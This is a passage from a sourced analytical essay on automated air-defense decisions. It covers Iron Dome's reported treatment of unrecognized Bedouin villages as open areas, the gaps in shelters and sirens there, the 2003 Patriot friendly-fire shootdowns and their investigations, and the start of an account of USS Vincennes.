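The three judges accepted that the state has a supreme duty to protect its citizens' lives but declined to order shelters during the fighting. They gave the state 30 days to explain its longer-term plans. Although they had no data on how the military used Iron Dome, they believed that it decided where and how to use the system on practical grounds, and that whether a village appeared on a map carried "no weight". That wording comes from the translation in the Association for Civil Rights in Israel's *High Court of Justice Refuses to Intervene in Lack of Protection* (2014), and the Negev Coexistence Forum's *Supreme Court Denied Urgent Petition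 for Immediate Protection for Bedouin Villages* (2014) has a translation with the same meaning.

The judges were expressing trust in the military, which isn't evidence about what the software did. Their contrast between practical considerations and maps is also doubtful, because a commander may have practical reasons for saving interceptors, but the computer still needs a map to determine which rockets not to intercept. The judges could have been wrong about that map even if they were right about where the batteries stood.

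### What the court did next

In spring 2015, the state offered a plan that included emergency drills, training for local officials, leaflets, and stores of sandbags and concrete pipes. The petitioners objected that none of this would save a family if a rocket hit its shack. In the Association for Civil Rights in Israel's reply to the state (2015), they also disputed the claim that the state was allocating protection according to risk alone. Seven unrecognized villages were within the range from Gaza that the state itself considered more dangerous, yet as far as the petitioners knew, the villages had received none of the shelters bought since a 2014 cabinet decision. The state had put some of those shelters in Yeruham, a town outside that range.

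At a hearing on July 6, 2015, the court pressed the state to broaden the plan by putting more shelters near schools and other public buildings and to report back within 60 days. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to state* (2015) described this as a suggestion. The state had already said it was willing in principle to place shelters in the villages, including unrecognized ones. The Justice Ministry also said the state had integrated the villages into Iron Dome's protected space.

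The shelter proposal produced little. The Home Front Command later argued that a few shelters near schools could cause a dangerous rush to enter, and that many Jewish communities near Gaza lacked protection too. It considered it dozens of times more important that people caught in the open follow its instructions, such as lying down or finding a ditch, than that they have scattered portable shelters. The court dismissed the petition on March 26, 2017, according to Piller. It accepted the state's plan and reasoned that covering one area would expose another, but expected officials to update their solutions with equality in mind if the threat changed. In January 2025 it dismissed a new petition, holding that the extent of the state's duty depends on security, public and budgetary considerations.

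### Whether Iron Dome still treats the villages as open

Officials have described the villages' status very differently over the years:

| Date | Source | Position on interception |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Army, to Haaretz | The injured girls' home is in an open area |
| July 2014 | State officials in court | Refused to say whether Iron Dome covers the villages |
| July 2015 | Justice Ministry | The state has integrated the villages into the protected space |
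| June 2021 | Defense minister | Iron Dome covers every continuous cluster of buildings, including in the villages |
| October 2023 | Ministry of Social Equality | The villages now count as populated instead of open |

The 2021 statement was a reply to Saeed al-Harumi, a Bedouin member of parliament, who had asked whether Iron Dome defined the villages as open (Knesset (2021)). The minister, Benny Gantz, referred to continuous clusters, so it is unclear how the system treats scattered homes. If the software required houses to be within 50 meters of each other, for example, a hamlet with 100 meters between houses would contain no cluster.

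The 2023 notice is the best evidence for the residents' claim about the past. Piller reports that on October 18, eleven days after the Hamas attack, the ministry announced that all areas of the unrecognized villages had been reclassified in the Iron Dome system from "open area" to "populated area". That change would seem unnecessary if the villages had been fully inside the protected space since 2015. The earlier statements may have been wrong, or they may have been narrowly true because batteries could reach the villages or because the map included their densest parts and left the rest open.

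There is much less evidence about the present. According to the Negev Coexistence Forum's 2023 paper, official spokesmen now say that the protected area includes the whole region of the villages. The Forum's *Civil Defense Infrastructure Disparities in Bedouin Communities in the Negev* (2026) states that missile interception systems "often" class such areas as open, but cites no source. New Lines reports that residents told the spokesman of the villages' regional council that, in practice, the military makes a serious effort to intercept missiles only around Beersheba and the Nevatim air base. The military has given no clear answer when asked about the unrecognized villages.

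Residents can report where rockets land, but they usually can't know why a battery held fire. The same limitation applies to two claims about the villages. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (2022) states that Iron Dome failed to intercept several rockets because the villages don't appear on maps as populated, and an interviewee told Amnesty International UK that the military treated the villages "as if it were an open area". Both could be right, but the rockets would also have landed if the battery had been out of range or had missed.

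The death toll doesn't settle the matter either. The Forum's 2023 paper lists seven Bedouin whom rockets killed in the first weeks of the war, six of them children. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Compilation of Reports on Government Bodies' Handling of Emergency Situations* (2026) counts at least 20 civilian deaths from southern launches through November 2024, so the Bedouin share may be as high as a third. The Regional Council for Unrecognized Villages (2023) gives a similar figure and puts the Bedouin villages' share of the population at about 1.5 percent. (Piller's figure of 17 rocket deaths from the unrecognized villages on October 7 alone is probably too high. Local leaders told The Independent that 21 Bedouin died that day, seven of them from missiles.)

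The disparity is large, but flimsy houses and a lack of shelters and sirens would produce one even if Iron Dome defended everyone equally. At least two of the seven died in al-Bat, which the Forum lists as a recognized settlement.

The dispute could be settled with Iron Dome's maps and engagement logs. The maps would have to cover particular dates, such as July 2014, June 2021 and today, and include the rule for deciding what counts as populated. The logs would show each rocket's predicted impact point, whether a battery could reach it, how many interceptors were left and whether the crew fired. An investigator could then compare rockets heading for a village with rockets heading for a kibbutz of similar size on the same day. The logs alone would not be enough, because if the system classed the village as open ground, every decision to hold fire would appear correct.

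The military could show these records to an auditor without publishing them. The comptroller's office has at least looked into aerial defense, which State Comptroller of Israel (2025) lists among its audit subjects. In December 2023, three parliamentary committees asked for a briefing on how Iron Dome protected the main Bedouin population clusters. They scheduled a follow-up session for March 2024, but it was canceled, and Piller found no sign of another by June 2025.

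### Shelters and sirens

The shelter gap is much better documented. The comptroller found that about 3.2 million residents of Israel, a third of the population, lacked standard protection in January 2025. The problem was worst among the Negev Bedouin, for whom standard protection was "entirely unavailable" in emergencies. According to Ynet's *One-third of Israelis lack adequate protection against missile attacks, report warns*, only 37 of Israel's 11,775 public shelters are in Arab localities, and eight of those are unusable.

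Arab citizens make up about a fifth of the population, so a proportional share would be more than 2,300 public shelters. But public shelters are only one form of protection, and many newer homes have reinforced rooms. An earlier comptroller's report that Piller cites found that 46 percent of Arab residents had no standard form of protection in 2018, compared with 26 percent of the general population. That gap is still serious, but it is far smaller than the gap in public shelters.

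New Lines cites the comptroller's finding that 165,000 Negev Bedouin live in unregistered structures, some of them outside the unrecognized villages. By January 2025, these areas had received 135 portable shelters and 64 Hesco barriers, which are roofless enclosures with walls of sand-filled containers. A portable shelter of this type usually holds at most 20 people, and a barrier at most 100. At those capacities, they could hold 9,100 people, or 5.5 percent of the residents. This figure overstates the protection, because many people live too far away to reach a shelter or barrier in time, and a roofless barrier can't stop a direct hit.

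A March 2025 report by the Knesset's research center gave lower numbers, 44 standard shelters and 32 sandbag ones, according to Ynet's *Innovative algorithm aims to protect Negev Bedouin villages from missile attacks*. The two counts may cover different areas or types of shelter. The Knesset researchers also found that 21 percent of Bedouin schools in the Negev had no protection, and that the state lacked up-to-date data on which homes were protected.

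Israeli law contributes to the shortage of shelters in unrecognized Bedouin villages. It makes owners responsible for private shelters and local authorities responsible for public ones, a position the army repeated in a 2024 reply to an information request. Owners in an unrecognized village can't legally build a shelter, and no local authority is responsible for the village. One resident told New Lines that inspectors had filled in a shelter he dug during the war.

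Residents of many villages also hear no siren. In 2021, the comptroller reported that the Home Front Command had installed no warning systems in the unrecognized villages as of May 2020. The Command gave practical reasons, including the need for a proper electricity supply and solid public buildings, and considered its phone app a good substitute. According to the Forum's 2023 paper, it also described a difficulty in spending public money on "a settlement that is not legally regulated". Officials thus openly gave weight to a village's legal status when deciding about sirens, although the judges had assumed the military didn't do so with Iron Dome. In 2025, the Knesset researchers still couldn't establish whether the Command's alerts covered every Bedouin community.

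Better interception wouldn't remove the need for shelters, because debris from intercepted missiles can still injure people. In April 2024, a missile fragment fell through the roof of a home in the unrecognized village of al-Fura and critically injured seven-year-old Amina al-Hassouni. In March 2026, a large fragment of an intercepted Iranian missile came through another family's roof and broke a doctor's leg.

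### Choosing shelter sites with an algorithm

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev learned that the Home Front Command planned to spend 100 million shekels on shelters in the Bedouin villages, and asked how it would choose the sites. According to Ynet, they and several partners built a tool for placing the shelters. They took aerial image data from Microsoft that showed 60,000 structures and removed those that looked agricultural or too small to live in, leaving 37,000 homes. An algorithm then searches for the sites that bring the most households within reach of a shelter without covering the same ones twice.

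Planners usually write a problem of this kind as

$$\max \sum_i y_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i \le \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j, \qquad \sum_j x_j \le P$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if site $j$ gets a shelter and 0 otherwise, $N_i$ is the set of sites that people in home $i$ can reach in time, and $P$ is the number of shelters available. The first constraint lets $y_i$ be 1, meaning home $i$ is covered, only if at least one site in $N_i$ has a shelter.

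The method includes homes whatever their village's legal status, but it still relies on judgments about whom to protect first. The formula above gives a home with ten people the same weight as a home with two, and it assumes a shelter can hold any number of people. When there are few shelters, the best sites by this measure are in dense clusters. If one site reaches 30 homes and another reaches three, the three isolated families wait until planners have used all the better sites.

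The filter matters even more, because any home it removes is left out of the sum. The researchers discarded 23,000 structures. If one in a hundred was really a home, the plan would leave out 230 households. Families in small metal shacks would be the most likely to be left out, because shacks look most like sheds from the air, and they also give the least protection.

### Places missing from the data

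The same thing can happen in the asset-based model of interceptor allocation, which adds up the value of each surviving place. A village that isn't on the list adds nothing to the total, as if its asset weight were zero. An official reviewing a table of weights would probably question a zero beside a village of 2,000 people, but would have no entry to question if the village were missing from the table. A village can be left out without anyone deciding that its people don't matter, if someone reuses a planning map that another department drew to record which settlements are legal.

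If Iron Dome did class the villages as open, that rule was misaligned with the state's own stated standard. In the 2017 ruling, Justice Yoram Danziger wrote that the duty to protect life applies to everyone, whether or not the place where they live is "recognized". But the omission may sometimes have been deliberate. Merav Michaeli, a member of parliament, told a committee in July 2014 that every government office she had asked about protection said the illegal settlements were "out of the discussion". If so, the omission was a policy, and the dispute is over who is entitled to set the defense's purpose. Whatever the original reason, officials have known about the complaint since at least the 2014 hearing, so any village that is still mislabeled remains so because nobody with the authority to correct the label has done so.

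A safer default would be to treat any group of buildings visible from the air as inhabited until someone shows that it is empty. This would waste some interceptors on barns. The Forum's 2023 paper reports that at least 30 of the more than 4,000 rockets fired at Israel in May 2021 fell in the unrecognized villages. As a rough estimate, firing two interceptors at each of those 30 would have taken 60, one battery's full load. Some of the 30 probably fell between houses, where intercepting them would not have saved anyone.

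## Investigations of the 2003 Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns

The Israeli military has not released the maps and engagement logs that could settle the dispute over the Bedouin villages. Investigators saw much more of the evidence on the Patriot friendly-fire incidents in Iraq. In the first two weeks of the American-led invasion, which began in March 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and a U.S. Air Force F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar.

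Patriot batteries were in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles, not to shoot down aircraft, according to the public summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Crews could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles. In both shootdowns, the system displayed a missile where there was none, and the crews applied the rules for missiles.

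### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing two airmen. *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, published in the Los Angeles Times the following month, named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

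The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry. The board named eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot.

One factor was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which relied on the flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The definition was very broad because it had to cover the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land matched it. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT engineering thesis on the accident, adds that the pilot was making a combat landing, staying high until close to the base and then diving toward the runway. The board thought the definition should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

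The Tornado's IFF equipment should still have saved it. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF code, unencrypted Mode 1 and encrypted Mode 4. Ground staff tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF query during the mission, and it thought a power failure was the most likely explanation. Some power failures didn't trigger the cockpit warning, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for returning without IFF.

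The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The board believed the missing codes made the accident more likely. If the power failure disabled both modes, however, loading them would have made no difference.

The battery also had limited information because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew was working alone, not that the software was firing by itself. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

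The British board said the crew had about one minute to act, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, gave less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, but neither the board nor Hawley explained when the interval began. A minute might be enough to call the next battery, but ten seconds leaves time for little more than accepting or rejecting what is on the screen.

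The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But if the missile had been real, it could have destroyed their radar and perhaps killed them while they waited. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

U.S. Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF transponder. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported his government's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. Both governments agreed that the IFF had failed, but only the British findings explain why that failure was enough for the crew to shoot down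 a friendly aircraft.

### The F-16

On March 24, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side mistook the battery for an enemy missile system.

Very little else about this incident is official. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported, without giving a source, that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If the report is correct, no one was at the controls to stop a launch.

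The pilot may have prevented a third shootdown. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the radar had locked on in preparation for firing, but many locks ended without a launch. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Lambeth's account that "more than a few" aircrews caught by a Patriot radar released chaff, maneuvered hard and called for someone to make the battery break its lock.

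The pilot faced much the same problem as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Both had a signal that suggested an imminent attack, and waiting could be fatal, but the signal was much weaker evidence than it seemed. About 60 friendly Patriot units were in the region, so a radar lock could easily come from one of them.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any more launches. According to Hawley's 2017 account, the batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

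Shortly after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to an aircraft carrier from the area around Karbala, southwest of Baghdad. A Patriot battalion's screens showed a ballistic missile. The track was false, and Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

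The director only wanted to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode and had a missile track to shoot at, so returning a launcher to ready made it fire. Two interceptors flew toward the missile's supposed position. The newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3, turns on its own seeker as it approaches and steers into whatever it detects. In Hawley's view, the seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

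The standby rule prevented unwanted launches only while the launchers stayed on standby. It didn't assign anyone to approve individual targets. In semi-automatic mode, preparing a launcher and approving a shot are separate actions, but under the standby rule a single order did both. According to Hawley, the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

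Central Command's summary instead emphasizes how each unit's report made the others more confident that the aircraft was a missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command post, which also labeled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the aircraft and concluded that it was the target. The summary also found that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", without specifying which procedures, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC story.

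Agreement between two radars is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each battery shows a false missile for one friendly aircraft in a thousand. If the errors are independent, both batteries will be wrong about the same aircraft only once in a million. If the same interference affects both, they can be wrong together as often as once in a thousand, in which case the second report adds no evidence.

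Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed how a Patriot radar could mistake an aircraft for a missile. A radar measures distance by timing its echoes. If a pulse from a second Patriot radar bounces off an aircraft and arrives a ten-thousandth of a second late, the first radar can read it as a "ghost" object about 15 kilometers farther away in the same direction. The added distance also makes the ghost seem higher. An aircraft 9 kilometers up and 30 kilometers away would produce a ghost about 13.5 kilometers up. Postol calculated that at some altitudes and radar spacings, the ghost would move like a short-range ballistic missile.

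Postol's title calls his explanation a guess. The Army command in charge of Patriot said that interference between electronic signals could have contributed to the shootdown, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, but that doesn't confirm the particular mechanism Postol proposed.

### Warnings before the war

The Army had seen Patriot report false missiles before the shootdowns. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Dallas television crew living with the same battalion in Kuwait a few weeks earlier saw soldiers watching what appeared to be a ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said afterward that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Riggs saw an officer write daily reports about the false tracks for higher command, but saw no change in the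 rules for firing.

A Patriot battery in Jordan had the same problem before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. Douglas's Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) confirms that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan didn't share information about such anomalies. Pilots didn't hear about them either, according to Riggs.

Riggs's sources also describe a near miss on the night White died. About 100 miles to the south, the label for the second F/A-18 on another battery's screen changed from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. The crew had orders to launch, but they had more time than the battery near Karbala, so they checked the flight data first and held fire. One screen would have shown either crew whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

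These details come from unnamed soldiers, so they deserve some caution. For example, Riggs's Army sources said the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, which contradicts the British inquiry. Electronic records might have settled such points, but none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

The missing data may explain a more important disagreement. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report that the Patriot recommended firing at the F/A-18 and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny". In Hawley's version, no operator approved the shot because the system was in automatic mode. Training operators to check recommendations might have saved White if the first account is right, but if Hawley is right, it was more urgent to separate the order to get ready from the act of firing.

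### Where the investigators differ

| Source | Incidents | Main causes | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | All three | Poor IFF, little shared information, largely automatic operation | Fix IFF, connect the systems, give operators more control |
| Ministry of Defence | Tornado | Broad missile definition, IFF fault, isolated battery and five other factors | Better IFF checks and warnings, closer airspace planning |
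| Hawley, 2007 | Both shootdowns | Automation added without enough thought for operators, training by rote | Redesign the crew's role, develop real expertise |
| Hawley, 2017 | Both shootdowns | Automatic mode unsuited to Patriot's surroundings, too much trust in it | Learn when to trust the system, train on hard cases, test designs earlier |
| McCarthy | Tornado | Missing safeguards at every level of command | Independent IFF checks, limits on isolated batteries, narrower missile definitions |

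The British board and the Defense Science Board both blamed IFF. The British board looked for a fault in one aircraft, while the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. The wider failure matters more for the decision to fire. Even at the 2 percent failure rate in the earlier IFF example, 820 friendly flights would have failed to answer. A missing reply was therefore poor evidence of an enemy, yet the computer counted it toward classifying a track as a missile.

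McCarthy analyzed the accident with a method from Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer. Leveson treats safety as a matter of control, in which each level of an organization has to set limits on the level below and get reliable information back about whether those limits are working. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, so investigators using the method look for missing limits and bad information as well as broken equipment.

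Applying the method to the Tornado shootdown reveals contributing factors well beyond the Patriot crew's actions. Air commanders wrote approach procedures that didn't account for where the Patriot batteries stood. The RAF checked only one IFF mode before takeoff. Battalion headquarters could have told the crew by radio to narrow the definition of an anti-radiation missile, a prioritization rule that the crew could have changed by hand. Douglas's paper suggests that no one thought of this because soldiers knew very little about the tables of settings that control how Patriot operates in combat, or where the numbers came from.

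McCarthy also says that letting the battery operate without a data link was a conscious decision. The troops nearby needed protection from missiles, and the equipment was late. The decision may have been reasonable, but it moved some of the risk from soldiers on the ground to aircrews who had no say in it. McCarthy couldn't establish whether the battalion considered that risk. The thesis relies mainly on the British and Defense Science Board summaries, so some of its explanations of commanders' actions are inferences.

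According to Hawley's 2007 report, a series of Army tests before the shootdowns had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers didn't fully fix the software and crew training didn't include the warnings. Evaluators tended to dismiss such problems as training issues to sort out later, and nobody sorted them out. Hawley quotes the Army's classified inquiry, which described Patriot as "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

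It is therefore surprising that, according to Hawley's 2017 account, the Army board also recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the F/A-18 engagement after launch. The board held that there was enough evidence at the time to terminate it. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and the reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

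The timing supports Hawley. White's father said the interceptors destroyed the aircraft within ten seconds of the pilot seeing them launch, so the director would have had to notice the launch, doubt the track and stop the interceptors in that time. The crew farther south shows that someone could check the evidence, but that checking took time. A Central Command spokeswoman later said that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so senior officers may have rejected the board's recommendation.

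A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board had confirmed that the system performed as designed. Apart from the false tracks, that may well be true, but a rule can work as designed and still be misaligned. The British board complained that the design covered every anti-radiation missile in the world, when the crews faced only Iraq's.

### Built for a heavier attack

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, the 1970s defense against nuclear missiles. Once Safeguard had permission to start an engagement, its computers did nearly all the rest.

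Patriot got an automatic mode partly because Safeguard's was available and partly because it might help in a Cold War emergency. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army told crews not to use the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles came in too fast for semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was delighted with the results, Hawley writes, and began to rely on the mode. But Patriot may have had almost no success against the Scuds. Congress's auditors later found that it had intercepted at most four of 47, according to the copied NBC story.

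In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned about Patriot's use of automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley has some stake in this version of events, and the remark about Safeguard is one engineer's recollection. The test results in the 2007 report are stronger evidence that the Army had reason to expect trouble.

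The Defense Science Board considered largely automatic operation appropriate for heavy missile attacks, with operators trained to trust the software. In such attacks, a delay of seconds could let several missiles through, and most fast objects on the screen would be hostile. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

The effect of this imbalance is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the chance that a friendly sortie ends in a mistaken shootdown, $N$ the number of friendly sorties and $M$ the number of real missiles engaged. The share of engagements that are fratricide is

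$$\frac{Ns}{Ns + M}$$

Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties gives an $s$ of 1 in 20,500, which seems very safe. But Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so friendly aircraft made up 2/11, or 18 percent, of its engagements. If Iraq had fired enough missiles for Patriot to engage 900, and the system had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 2/902, or about 0.2 percent.

A tester might call the software excellent if shown only the second figure, or refuse to let it into service if shown only the first, though both figures describe the same errors. To bring the share down to 1 percent with only nine real missiles, Patriot would have had to shoot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties, 22 times lower than the actual rate.

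A pilot mostly cares about the risk per flight, which stays at 1 in 20,500 however many missiles the enemy fires. An officer deciding how far to trust automatic launches needs to know what share of launches are mistakes.

Both numbers are rough. If each sortie carried the same independent risk, two losses would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, so the risk for those that did was higher than the average. The comparison with 900 missiles also assumes that a heavier attack wouldn't change the number of errors, but more radar activity and more frightened crews might well increase it.

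Crews also saw hundreds of false missile tracks, according to Riggs, and must have rejected nearly all of them. If there were 300, only about 7 percent of the missile tracks were real, even counting all 23 missiles Iraq is known to have fired. On the day after White's death, the same battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command post and had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

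### The nine missiles

Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board called the missile defense a "substantial success", counting eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claimed success in all nine engagements and said Patriot had undoubtedly saved many lives. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation told SpaceNews that it had likely saved hundreds.

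No one can check that number, but it isn't absurd. The Army told Riggs that the first missile Patriot shot down was heading toward an assembly area with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Commanders also feared chemical warheads.

The perfect score counts only the missiles that Patriot engaged. Of the 14 others that Iraq fired, four were out of range and one exploded after launch, according to the Arms Control Association. The Army gave no explicit reason for not engaging the other nine, though it implied that at least three were heading for places where they would do no harm. Patriot stopped none of Iraq's cruise missiles, which fly low and can look like aircraft on radar. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles in defended areas is still very good.

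Suppose commanders could only have accepted or rejected automatic mode as a whole, and that without it all nine missiles would have got through. As before, $H$ is the harm of letting an attacker through and $F$ is the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Accepting automatic mode would have been right if $9H > 2F$, meaning that losing a friendly aircraft was less than four and a half times as bad as letting a missile through. Many commanders would have accepted that trade-off.

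A narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile, a working cockpit warning or an order that clearly separated "get ready" from "fire" could have helped protect friendly aircraft with little or no loss of missile defense. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, also told SpaceNews that operators could probably have had more say without slowing engagements much. That is less certain for the shortest-range missiles, which left about 90 seconds for detection and engagement combined.

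### What changed afterward

The first change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, unless an Air Force controller approved the particular shot. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Patriot didn't fire again during the invasion, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. By luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

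Other changes addressed particular faults. The RAF's commander recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after takeoff and a cockpit warning that worked in all failure modes. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The U.S. Army gave Patriot battalions satellite radios and changed the software that identifies and classifies aircraft. It also added situations like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, though Hawley says the Army didn't lengthen the training much.

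The Army also restricted automatic mode. According to Brookings, a later Army manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews can use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The rule depends on how the system classifies a target, so it wouldn't clearly have protected either aircraft in 2003. The system had labeled one an anti-radiation missile and showed a ballistic missile in place of the other.

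In 2006 the Army tested a large set of software fixes, along with a new battalion command center meant to help officers understand the situation better before they fired. Hawley's 2007 report says that mistaken shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The soldiers had not met the required training standard before the test, so the result doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the software and how much from the crews. The request to release the software still mostly left out the problems with training and human performance.

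A decade later, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Neither account gives an error rate, so Patriot may have improved a good deal without becoming safe. An improvement on 2003 would be hard to prove, because even a test with no mistakes would need about 61,000 realistic friendly sorties to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate had fallen below 1 in 20,500. Several shootdowns in a test with far fewer sorties would suggest either that the test was much harder than the war or that the problem remains.

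## Investigations of other mistaken shootdowns

Crews using systems other than Patriot have also shot down civilian and friendly aircraft. Peculiarities of Patriot, such as an automatic mode inherited from a nuclear defense, might explain its 2003 shootdowns, but they can't explain these others. Three of these other cases have published inquiries, and in all three a person decided to fire.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

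On the morning of July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. The crew told Captain William Rogers that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and about seven minutes after takeoff he ordered them to fire. Two missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported.

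Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The report opens with a review by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who concluded that the ship's sensors had collected accurate data. The data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code, but the crew believed that it was diving toward them and sending a military code.

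The military code probably came from a different aircraft. To read an IFF signal, the operator set a "range gate", the distance from which the equipment would accept signals. The gate didn't follow a moving target, so the operator had to keep adjusting it by hand. If it stayed on Bandar Abbas after the airliner left, the equipment could pick up a signal from another aircraft there, most likely an F-14 on the ground, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the Navy's chief historian. An officer had a sailor look for the flight in the airline schedule, but the sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the flight was late.

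Crowe found the report of a dive the most puzzling mistake, and the inquiry couldn't explain it. Cox traces it to a reassigned track number. Vincennes had been following the airliner as track 4474, and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, as 4131. When the computer matched the two tracks, it kept the frigate's number and gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending toward its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet.

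Three other crew members supported the report of a dive, though Crowe wasn't sure they had reached that conclusion independently. If they had all looked up the same number, their agreement added no evidence. The ship's large display didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe recommended looking into adding this.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. When he aimed his ship's missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, the aircraft didn't respond. It also kept climbing and gave off no fighter radar signals. But Carlson assumed that the more advanced radar on Vincennes gave its crew better information, and didn't tell them.

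Crowe argued that none of the crew's errors was critical. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, and the crew had already labeled the track "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14. Crowe wrote that Rogers would have had to treat the track as a threat even without the wrong code, because an attacker might use a civilian code or fly in an airline corridor to disguise itself.

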